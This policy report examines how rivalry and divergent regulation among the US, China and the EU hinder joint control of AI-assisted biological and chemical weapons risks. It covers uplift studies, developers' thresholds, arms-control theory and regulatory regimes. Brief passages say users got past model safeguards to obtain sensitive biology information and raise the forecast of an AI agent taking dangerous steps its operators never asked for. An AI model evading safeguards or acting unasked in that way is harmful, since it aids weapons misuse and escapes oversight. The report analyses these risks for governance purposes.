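# Rivalry and divergent regulation among the United States, China and the European Union as an obstacle to joint control of AI-related weapons risks

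## The weapons risks and what joint control would require

Artificial intelligence (AI) models can now answer many questions in biology and chemistry as well as specialists can, and they can read papers, write code and plan experiments. Most people who use them this way work in medicine, agriculture or basic science. The same abilities could help somebody who wants a weapon, so the technology is *dual use*, meaning it has both peaceful and weapons uses. Developers respond with *safeguards*, measures to stop a model from helping with weapons, such as refusals, filters and checks on who the user is.

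A safeguard on AI models in one country does little about models in another. Someone whose request is refused by an American company's model can try a foreign one, or an *open-weight model*, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Economists call this a *weakest-link problem* because everyone's protection depends on the least protected member. This shared exposure gives the United States, China and the European Union a reason to act together. But Washington and Beijing are rivals, and all three regulate AI differently. The result is *fragmentation*, the coexistence of separate and partly incompatible rules, institutions and alliances on the same matter. Whether fragmentation blocks joint control depends a good deal on which danger governments are trying to control and how much they would have to agree on.

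### What AI can add, and what stays physical

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous bodies of text. A weapons maker could use one to find and explain research, plan experiments and work out why an attempt failed. A *biological design tool* is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other biological material. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*, a brief by former senior American policymakers, says that language models can give technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen, and that design tools can design new proteins and predict how a genetic change will affect an organism.

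In 2026 Stanford University and the Arc Institute announced that 16 AI-designed genomes had produced viruses that infect and kill bacteria, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), from the American policy research organisation RAND, stresses that these viruses do not infect people. In chemistry, researchers ran a drug-discovery model in reverse in 2022 and generated some 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026).

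Design tools usually take an expert to run, and language models may weaken that barrier. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models as agents that could browse, run software and take steps on their own. Many chose the right tool about 80% of the time when the question was abstract, but all did worse when it was part of a realistic scenario. They could operate the two tools in the test, though few did so with perfect consistency, and many of the failures came from mishandled data. Models that companies keep on their own servers often refused, especially when a task involved viral proteins. The need for expertise has therefore shrunk but not disappeared, and part of the remaining barrier is a safeguard that some developers install and others may not.

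None of this gives anyone the material for a weapon. Making one takes biological or chemical ingredients, equipment, a place to work and people with the manual skill to use them, then production in quantity and a way to spread the result. Specialists quoted in Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, a Romanian account of reporting by The Guardian, also say that information alone is not enough. Besides AI, governments can also control these physical steps, for example through *synthesis screening*, which means checking orders for synthetic DNA or RNA, and the customers who place them, for signs of danger.

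### How much help novices actually get

*Uplift* is the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system. It looks large in computer-based tests. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology tasks as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts who had only the internet on three of four benchmarks. Nine in ten participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

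*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped laboratory in Massachusetts to attempt tasks that together modelled how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet plus the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the misuse filters off. The other 76 had the internet only. Nobody taught either group the methods, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

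Four of the 77 people with access to a model completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that is not statistically significant. The group with models did better on other measures. It got further on 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, against 55.3% of the other group. When the team pooled all the tasks afterwards, it estimated that access to a model multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that access reduced success, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

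The trial had limited power to find a modest effect. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish, but few participants did. Active Site, which ran the trial, explains in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can swing the result. Hong and colleagues calculate that they had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The null result is therefore decent evidence against dramatic uplift from those models, but poor evidence against moderate uplift. The trial also supplied the laboratory and materials, so it did not measure how hard those are to get.

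One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk. The co-author also cautions that the trial covers only novices doing laboratory work. Studies of whether AI helps a team of experts design something new would be much harder to run.

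The larger gap is that the trial tested older models. Four new *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, came out while it was running, and more have followed. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio. The trial had counted 56 people in the model group as passing a planning step that needs only a computer, but the reviewers found that just 29 had gone to the bench with a workable plan and that the models had frequently given bad advice. Twelve of the 29 finished that task, so the success rate for the manual part may have been as high as 41%. The reviewers also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered.

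This weakens the reassuring interpretation of the trial, that lack of practical skill was the main obstacle. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue more broadly that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak safeguard, because the simplest kinds of misuse need only basic skills. However, the recount covers only one of several tasks. Uplift for novices was probably modest in mid-2025 and is probably larger now, but nobody has measured the increase in a laboratory trial of newer models.

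The co-author at METR proposes repeating such trials about twice a year. Late results may be tolerable for a model that runs on its developer's servers, since the company can tighten the safeguards afterwards, but not for a release that nobody can take back, such as an open-weight model.

### Developers' own thresholds

In the meantime, developers judge their models against thresholds they write themselves. The American company Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns novel weapons. When it released its model Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) treated the model as having reached CB-1 and concluded that it had not crossed CB-2.

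The CB-1 part of that judgement is more a precaution than a finding. Opus 5.5 is about as capable as earlier models that Anthropic had already placed in CB-1 to be safe. Anthropic writes of Mythos 5.1, a closely related model, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes the threshold. The label still leads Anthropic to run real-time filters on Opus 5.5 and restrict its help with some dual-use biology.

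To assess whether Opus 5.5 could help create novel weapons, Anthropic relies heavily on experts who probed the model by hand. They found that it struggled to come up with new ideas, sometimes misdescribed research because it had relied on abstracts, and made errors that users without the relevant expertise missed. These weaknesses make it a poorer substitute for a rare specialist. They may matter less to a team that already has specialists who can catch the errors. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced actors. It placed Mythos 5, like Opus 5.5, below CB-2, but called that judgement much less clear than earlier ones.

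The wording of the threshold has also changed. An earlier version referred to help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, whereas the current test is whether a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but it reads like a higher bar. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, noted how much the judgement depends on labour-intensive human testing. A foreign government that wanted to rely on a "below CB-2" judgement would therefore have to trust the company's definition, its choice of experts and its interpretation of their findings.

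### Three dangers that call for different coordination

A lone attacker or small group depends on outsiders for nearly everything: the model, the ingredients and the equipment. Such attackers would most likely seek pathogens and toxins that already exist, according to Digi24. Any of these suppliers can refuse, and ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) reports from a policy analysis that cutting off information and materials may be enough to stop them. Joint control would need to leave no easy supplier in any country. None of the three powers seems likely to gain from a terrorist's success, so they have little reason to disagree about this aim, despite their rivalry. They may still disagree about how to share the burden, because a strict rule on open-weight models, for instance, falls hardest on the country whose companies publish the most of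 them.

A government has laboratories, trained staff and possibly its own AI models, so a foreign chatbot's refusals would hinder a state weapons programme only slightly, if at all. The Soviet Union developed the Novichok nerve agents without AI. Filippa Lentzos of King's College London, quoted by Digi24, says that AI amplifies the expertise that well-equipped organisations already have, and experts regard this as the more immediate risk. Other governments mostly have to deter a state programme, but they can also bind one another by treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 (BWC) bans biological weapons but has no inspectorate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 (CWC), the OPCW, an organisation in The Hague, carries out inspections. Because the suspected danger is the rival state itself, every proposal for restraint raises the question of whether the other side will cheat.

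AI could also contribute to accidents, without anyone intending harm. Leaks from laboratories are "not uncommon", according to a BMJ article listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, and AI could increase the amount of risky work that laboratories attempt. An autonomous system might also take a dangerous step that its operators never asked for, though this is still a forecast. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project, bought materials for one or run unsupervised experiments to make a dangerous biological agent. In either case, neighbouring countries would need prompt information that they can believe, because an unexplained outbreak near a military laboratory looks much the same from abroad whether it began as a mistake or as an attack.

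### Five levels of coordination

"Joint control" can mean anything from a phone line to an inspectorate. The levels below run from weakest to strongest.

| Level | What governments do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange of information | Tell each other what they know about a risk | The yearly reports that BWC members submit on laboratories and outbreaks |
| Notification of incidents | Warn each other when something goes wrong | The *incident channel* for serious AI incidents, which the United States and China agreed in September 2026 |
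| Common standards | Use the same definitions and tests | A security benchmark that British and American government testers built with a private company |
| Parallel restrictions | Forbid or license the same things, each under its own law | The Australia Group, whose members align their export controls on chemical and biological goods |
| Verified limits | Accept a limit and let others check it | The CWC, with its declarations and inspections |

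Exchange and notification are *confidence-building measures*, voluntary steps that reduce misunderstanding without limiting what anyone can build. Rivals can agree on them because they require little, although a party that warns others about its own accident still reveals some information.

Common standards can start with a shared test, which can cover a rival country's models before its government agrees to anything, provided the models are open to outside testers. The benchmark in the table came from the security company Gray Swan and two *AI testing institutes*, government bodies that evaluate models. These were Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The benchmark measures a safeguard, how well models resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read, so it bears only indirectly on weapons, and the two governments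 behind it are close allies. Even so, Anthropic publishes results on it for the Chinese models Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM alongside those for its own models.

Parallel restrictions require more trust because each government relies on the others to enforce their own rules. The Australia Group includes the United States and the European Union but not China. Verified limits require less trust because they include *verification*, the use of agreed methods to check that a party keeps its commitments. Verification is harder for a trained model than for a chemical plant, where an inspector can count drums, because a model is a file and a government could show inspectors one copy while keeping another.

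Verified limits, the bottom row of the table, matter greatly only for state programmes, where a promise that nobody can check gives a rival little reason to hold back. Common standards and parallel restrictions would provide most of the protection against lone attackers, and the three powers could adopt them without inspecting one another's secret programmes. Accidents mainly require notification. Distrust between Washington and Beijing is therefore most damaging where the danger comes from a state, and a failure to agree on verified limits need not prevent the more modest arrangements.

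### The three powers

The United States is home to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and its federal government relies on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new official term for AI. The accord calls for internal monitoring and outside audits and names biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas needing safeguards, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). A White House task force whose remit includes biosecurity has 120 days to recommend further steps, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI, a Commerce Department agency now renamed CAISSI, evaluates advanced models. The administration plans to move three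 of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

China is the other main producer of advanced models, and several of its leading developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish open-weight versions. The central government regulates AI through technical standards and binding rules for particular kinds of service, such as recommendation algorithms and chatbots. China belongs to both the BWC and the CWC. It is also the main target of American export controls on advanced chips, so any talks about restricting technology for safety begin with the two countries already in dispute over restrictions meant to secure an advantage.

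The European Union has few frontier developers, but it has a general law on AI. The AI Act of 2024 obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission enforces those duties through its AI Office. The Act does not cover military uses or national security, which remain with the 27 member states. The Union has influence over American and Chinese companies through its market, because a developer that offers a model to European customers has to follow the Act wherever its headquarters are.

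## What theories of rivalry and arms control predict

States often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all. Political scientists and economists have offered several explanations, mostly developed with battleships, missiles and sea walls in mind. These explanations matter for AI because they suggest different remedies. Reassurance helps when a state races out of fear, but not when it would cheat anyway. Inspection deters cheating, but only where governments will accept inspectors.

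### Restraint or racing

In a simple model, two states each choose between restraint and racing. Restraint might mean holding a new AI model back until its weapons safeguards work, and racing might mean releasing it anyway. A state scores 3 if both hold back, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. The prospects for cooperation depend heavily on the remaining score, which a state gets for racing while the other holds back.

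Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If the other state holds back, a state gets 4 points by racing and 3 by holding back. If the other state races, it gets 1 point by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better by one point either way, so a state would race even if it were certain that the other would hold back. Both end up with 1 point when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this the Prisoner's Dilemma.

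Now suppose racing alone is worth only 2, perhaps because skipping safeguards to get ahead endangers the leader too. If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p, restraint is worth 3p + 0(1 − p), or 3p, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing when 3p is at least 1 + p, or when p is at least 50%. Neither state gains by racing if the other holds back, but each may still race if it expects the other to.

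The political scientist Robert Jervis used both games to explain why states arm. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), he points out that the version in which a state that races alone gets 2 has the same structure as the Stag Hunt, a story from the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters who all stay at their posts catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will chase the rabbit if he doubts that the others will stay, and if he voices his doubts, he gives them a reason to do the same. Governments may not consider the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, which compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did and if both did, but did not mention that both might refrain.

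Jervis argues that cooperation becomes more likely when mutual restraint brings more benefit, racing brings less, lone restraint does less harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. Small changes in these conditions can matter. For example, if the payoff for lone restraint were 0.5 instead of 0, restraint would be worthwhile for a side that saw at least a 1/3 probability of the other side also showing restraint.

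Even where racing alone yields 4, states can sustain restraint if they face the same choice over and over. Suppose each state holds back until the other races, and then races permanently. A state that breaks restraint gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, while mutual restraint yields 3 each round. Restraint is the better choice if a state values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. But the threat of retaliation works only if each state can see what the other did.

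People disagree about which score fits AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development because he feared that regulation would cede ground to China. Some researchers also believe that the first company to use its models to build ever better ones could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Someone who believes this will score racing alone at 4 or more. But the leading companies fear losing control of such systems, which is a reason for a lower score.

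None of the three powers is likely to gain from a terrorist's success, so a country that skips weapons safeguards gains a mostly commercial advantage. Its companies spend less on testing and turn away fewer legitimate biologists. For this narrower part of the problem, a value of 2 seems closer to the truth than 4, so what each side expects the others to do matters more than the temptation to cheat.

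### How a race wears down precautions

The two-state game treats precautions as all or nothing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) let competitors choose how careful to be. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster.

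A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is enmity and n is the number of teams. With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams take full precautions (2/2 = 1), while five teams choose a safety level of only 2/5, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Adding rivals reduces safety because a team's own carelessness harms it only if it wins, so a team that is less likely to win loses less by taking risks.

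The table applies the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* to four cases, all with μ at 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When competitors can all see each other's capabilities, the risk rises because the leader knows how close the race is. The leader then chooses the highest safety level that still keeps it ahead, which equals its lead divided by the enmity. A leader who is 0.3 ahead at an enmity of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

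Having more teams, or teams that know more about each other, does not always increase the danger. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take most of the risks. In that case, adding teams reduces the danger if capability matters much more than corner-cutting, because a weak team is less likely to win. When capability and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

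In this model, the disaster is an accident caused by the winner of the race, whereas the concern with weapons is usually that someone else will misuse an AI system. The argument applies to weapons safeguards only to the extent that they slow a developer down. Months of testing before a release do, but adding a filter to a finished system takes less time. The model also leaves out treaties, though Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could help teams escape the race to the bottom.

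Even so, the model suggests that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not end the race if American companies kept racing each other. It also casts some doubt on exchanging information, the lowest of the five levels of coordination, because news that a rival has nearly caught up could make a developer less careful. Reports on how safeguards failed are safer for rivals to share because they reveal less about who is ahead.

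### Defence that looks like a threat

States can end up in an arms race even when none of them wants to attack, because much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Jervis calls this the *security dilemma*. Britain needed a strong navy to protect its shipping, but the same navy could threaten any country with a coast or colonies. Good intentions do not solve the problem, because leaders cannot bind their successors to them.

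The dilemma is milder for a state that could survive being cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, could wait to see what others did, while Austria, with strong neighbours on all sides, felt compelled to interfere in their affairs. Jervis thinks the best situation is one in which a state loses little if others break an agreement, but much if cooperation collapses altogether. Defences against disease could help create this situation, because early detection of outbreaks and good hospitals limit the harm a cheat can do without threatening anyone. A large stock of vaccine against a rare agent, however, can look like preparation for an attack.

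Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, applies Jervis's work to AI and biological weapons in NTI's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). Governments can tell almost nothing about a user's intentions from biological tools, so they have to guess. Jervis found that leaders tend to assume the worst of a rival and to carry suspicion from one dispute into another. American politicians and executives talk of keeping China away from the most advanced AI, and some of them also say that such AI might end humanity. Paxton suggests that Beijing could see this exclusion as a threat whatever Washington says, and could then also reconsider whether the United States wants biological weapons.

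There is evidence for the first part of this. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, in War on the Rocks' *Triumph or Procrastination?* (2026), says that China suspects American talk of AI safety is a way to lock it into second place. That suspicion is about economic and technological rank, and extending it to biological weapons is conjecture. Paxton also says states have a reason to hold back, because biological weapons are slower and less predictable than other weapons.

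### Inspection that reveals too much

States often reject arms inspections, even though neither side would need to trust the other if each could see that the other was complying. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains that inspectors who can detect cheating may also learn where a country's forces are weak. An agreement has to reveal enough to deter the inspected state from cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

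Their model puts a number on "enough". Leaving aside the lower value of future gains, a state will comply if

*chance of exposure × value of the deal ≥ chance of success × advantage gained − cost of the attempt*

Suppose a secret weapons programme costs 1 and has a 20% chance of success in a given year. Success would bring an advantage worth 30, and exposure would end a deal worth 10. The expected gain from cheating, minus the programme's cost, is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. A programme that succeeds exposes itself, and the other side detects one that has not yet succeeded with probability τ, so the expected loss is (0.2 + 0.8τ) × 10. The loss equals the gain when τ is about 38%. If the advantage were worth 45, τ would have to be 75%.

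Now suppose that inspectors with a detection rate above 60% would also learn enough to make an attack worthwhile. If the advantage is worth 30, a deal is then possible at any detection rate from 38% to 60%. If it is worth 45, no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

Coe and Vaynman also show that two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, if inspections could reveal cheating and nothing else. On this view, the prospects for arms control depend on which other secrets lie close to what inspectors need to see, so distrust alone does not explain why arms control is rare.

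The idea has been tested on three periods. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because it feared that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections, but Britain resisted them for fear of exposing its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit battleships, which spies could count without inspections. During the Cold War, Washington and Moscow mostly limited weapons that each could monitor from outside. Three periods cannot show how common the problem is, although their arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries.

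The trade-off looks severe for AI. To verify a limit on what a model can do, inspectors would probably want its parameters and training records, which are also what a rival would most like to copy. Chatham House, a British research institute, holds that China cannot accept outside access to either, and that the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home. The Los Angeles Times reports that senior American officials doubt that anyone could verify or enforce an agreement. Outside tests of released models avoid the access problem, as counting battleships from a distance once did, but they reveal nothing about models a rival keeps secret.

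### Technologies that resist control

Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) sort technologies by two properties. The first is how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use. If the two look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. The second is *integration*, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. The wider the use, the more unrelated secrets an inspector might see. Vaynman and Volpe then examine 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves.

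| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles, as with long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspection is risky but often unnecessary, as with warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Inspection is demanding but tolerable, as with nuclear material | A "dead zone", as with drones and cyber weapons |

A technology can move from one cell to another, as missiles did. Talks on a missile freeze failed in the 1960s partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the United States demanded inspections, which the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the Soviet Union kept its missiles in silos, while its space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits on missiles.

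Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology since 1953 in the dead zone because dangerous organisms are microscopic, many have peaceful uses, and the technology is used in much of the economy. Chemistry is almost as widespread in civilian life, but chemical weapons have only a narrow military role, so foreign inspectors pose less of a military risk. This difference would help explain why the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections while the Biological Weapons Convention does not, and why governments failed to agree on a protocol to add them.

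The BWC is still an awkward case for the theory, because it bans weapons from a technology in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe count it as support because nobody can properly verify the ban. That is fair if the theory predicts weak inspection, but less so if it predicts that states will not agree at all.

Vaynman and Volpe predict that arms control will fail for AI, because military and civilian systems will probably look alike from outside and governments will not open up algorithms that also run much of their armed forces and economy. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, reaches a similar conclusion, calling it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. However, Vaynman and Volpe's data exclude technologies that merely improve other weapons. AI has more in common with those than with ships or missiles, so they are extrapolating from different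 kinds of technology.

They also suggest getting around the problem by regulating what states do instead of what they possess. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this by restricting the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, which is the easiest part to observe. But other states can then respond only after the damage, which could be very late with a contagious disease. *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) favors a comparison with disease, which is useful here because governments can warn each other of an outbreak without counting laboratories.

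### The laxest supplier

Rules that require companies to check their customers do not need foreign inspectors, but they still have a weakest-link problem. The economist Jack Hirshleifer illustrated this problem in 1983 with an island where each landowner builds a stretch of the sea wall, and everyone's protection from flooding depends on the lowest stretch.

Suppose three jurisdictions stop 95%, 90% and 40% of dangerous orders for synthetic DNA. A buyer who picks a jurisdiction at random succeeds 25% of the time on average, while a buyer who chooses the laxest succeeds 60% of the time. If the strictest jurisdiction improves from 95% to 99%, the random buyer's chance falls only to about 24%, and the other buyer's stays at 60%. If the laxest improves from 40% to 80% instead, the random buyer's chance falls to about 12% and the other buyer's to 20%.

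The strict jurisdictions would therefore gain more by helping the laxest one than by perfecting their own controls. If the laxest jurisdiction belongs to a rival, the rival may see offers of help as interference. But the country that stops only 40% of orders is as exposed to an attack as its neighbours, so the situation is closer to the Stag Hunt than to the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The arithmetic is exaggerated in some respects, because a foreign supplier may not deliver, customs officers may stop a parcel, and a buyer may not know who is laxest. The arithmetic fits open-weight models better, since nobody has to ship them across a border.

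### Many institutions instead of one treaty

The theories so far seem to favour a single agreement that covers everyone, and to predict that states will not reach it. Other scholars doubt that a single agreement is the right goal. Writing about climate change in 2011, the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that a *regime complex*, a loose set of overlapping institutions in which none has authority over the rest, can work better than one comprehensive treaty. Governments can fit each institution to a particular problem and change it as they learn more.

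The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies the idea of a regime complex to AI. Separate bodies can work on science, access and military use at the same time. Each can choose its members, so a small group can go ahead where a global body would stall, and each can start with voluntary principles instead of waiting years for a treaty. The paper also acknowledges that, with nobody in charge, institutions may leave gaps or duplicate work, and a government that dislikes one body can turn to another or found its own. It expects such moves especially between rivals such as the United States and China, and cites cyberspace as an example of how badly these disputes can fragment governance.

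Flexible membership is useful for developing and sharing good tests, because a group of careful countries benefits from them no matter who else joins. But it helps against a buyer who looks for the laxest supplier only if at least one of the institutions includes the countries with weak controls.

There is also some reason for optimism about cooperation between the United States and China, at least against private attackers. Analysts quoted by the Taipei Times (2026) say Xi Jinping and Trump share the fear that AI could help people design biological weapons, despite their competition over the technology. Wormuth, in *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*, also sees common security interests between the two presidents. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, propose a dialogue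 that would first build a common understanding and leave specific outcomes for later. According to an analysis in War on the Rocks, states have managed arms control in tense periods as well as calm ones, but mutual interest may not be enough, because agreements still have to balance transparency against secrecy.

Chatham House is much gloomier, arguing that lasting governance of AI may come only after a crisis, once doing nothing is clearly more damaging politically than coordinating. Besides the rivalry, it notes that international bodies cannot enforce much and that private companies hold most of the expertise. It contrasts an estimated $527 billion of capital spending by the largest cloud companies in 2026 with the €1 billion that the European Union set aside to enforce and implement its AI Act. Governments also increasingly disagree about basic facts, which makes it hard to agree on how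 serious a risk is.

Part of this account is out of date. Chatham House describes an American government that prefers no regulation and global talks at a standstill. By September 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times, the administration had come to support a loose federal framework for releases of the most advanced models. The United States and China agreed on the incident channel that month without an AI-assisted weapons attack forcing them to. Chatham House could reply that the channel is not the substantive and durable system it had in mind.

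A crisis might not produce that system either. It would make racing look more dangerous, which by Jervis's reasoning favors cooperation, but inspections would still expose as many secrets. If Coe and Vaynman are right, even frightened governments would agree to warnings and domestic controls more readily than to inspections. An outbreak of disputed origin could also set the two countries against each other.

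### Predictions that evidence can test

The absence of a comprehensive treaty is consistent with nearly all of these theories, so it is weak evidence for any one over the others. Better evidence comes from what states agree to, what they refuse and when.

- **Races and precautions.** If racing wears down safeguards, developers should test less or loosen their own thresholds when a competitor gets close. Safeguards that become stricter during a close race would count against this.
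- **Secrets.** The United States and China should accept warnings and outside tests of released models well before they let each other examine unreleased models or military laboratories. A deal that opened those to a rival's inspectors would be strong evidence against Coe and Vaynman.
- **Technology.** Chemical weapons should remain easier to inspect than biological ones, and any agreement on AI should cover conduct more than capability.
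- **Shopping around.** People with harmful aims should gravitate towards the most permissive models and suppliers. If most of them simply use the best-known product, the weakest link matters less than the example above implies, at least for now.
- **Common interest.** Washington and Beijing should both restrict private access to dangerous materials, even when relations are bad and even without an agreement. If either leaves an obvious gap open to gain an advantage, the shared interest is weaker than its advocates believe.
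- **Crisis.** Binding coordination should follow disasters and stall between them. An enforceable agreement reached in a quiet period would contradict Chatham House, and so, in part, would a disaster after which the two countries cooperated less.

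## How American, European and Chinese rules treat weapons risks

Whether the United States, China or the European Union is the laxest supplier of AI models depends on which of their rules are binding. As of December 2026, the European Union has a binding law that covers weapons risks from the most capable general-purpose models. The United States has no such federal law, though California has one and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. China has binding rules for AI services and for dangerous biological work, but it addresses AI-assisted weapons mainly through guidance.

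| | European Union | United States (federal) | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | General-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, plus others the Commission designates | None by law | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties falling on developers that earn over $500 million a year | Generative AI services open to the public in China, whatever the model's size |
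| **Chemical and biological risk named** | Yes, in a code that developers can use to show compliance | Yes, in a policy plan and a voluntary accord | Yes, in the law | Yes, in guidance |
| **Testing** | Evaluation and adversarial testing by law, outside evaluators under the code | Voluntary, with CAISI | No set test, but developers must publish how they assess risk | Security assessment of some services, mostly of their content |
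| **Who must hear of an incident** | The AI Office, within 2 to 15 days under the code | Nobody, by law | The state's emergency office within 15 days, or an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The relevant authorities, including when users break the law |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service, plus penalties under other laws |

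The operations in the first row are the calculations that computers perform while training a model. Regulators count them because a developer can estimate the total before anyone has tested the model, and models trained with more computing have usually been more capable.

### The European law and its code

The AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities and could cause widespread harm. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. That power is useful against weapons risks because a small model that has learned from a larger one may help a weapons maker as much as the larger one does.

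The developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft, according to the copy of *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. Article 55 does not mention weapons, but a code that independent experts drafted for the Commission does. The safety chapter of this *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents as one of four categories of risk that developers must always assess. The other three categories are loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

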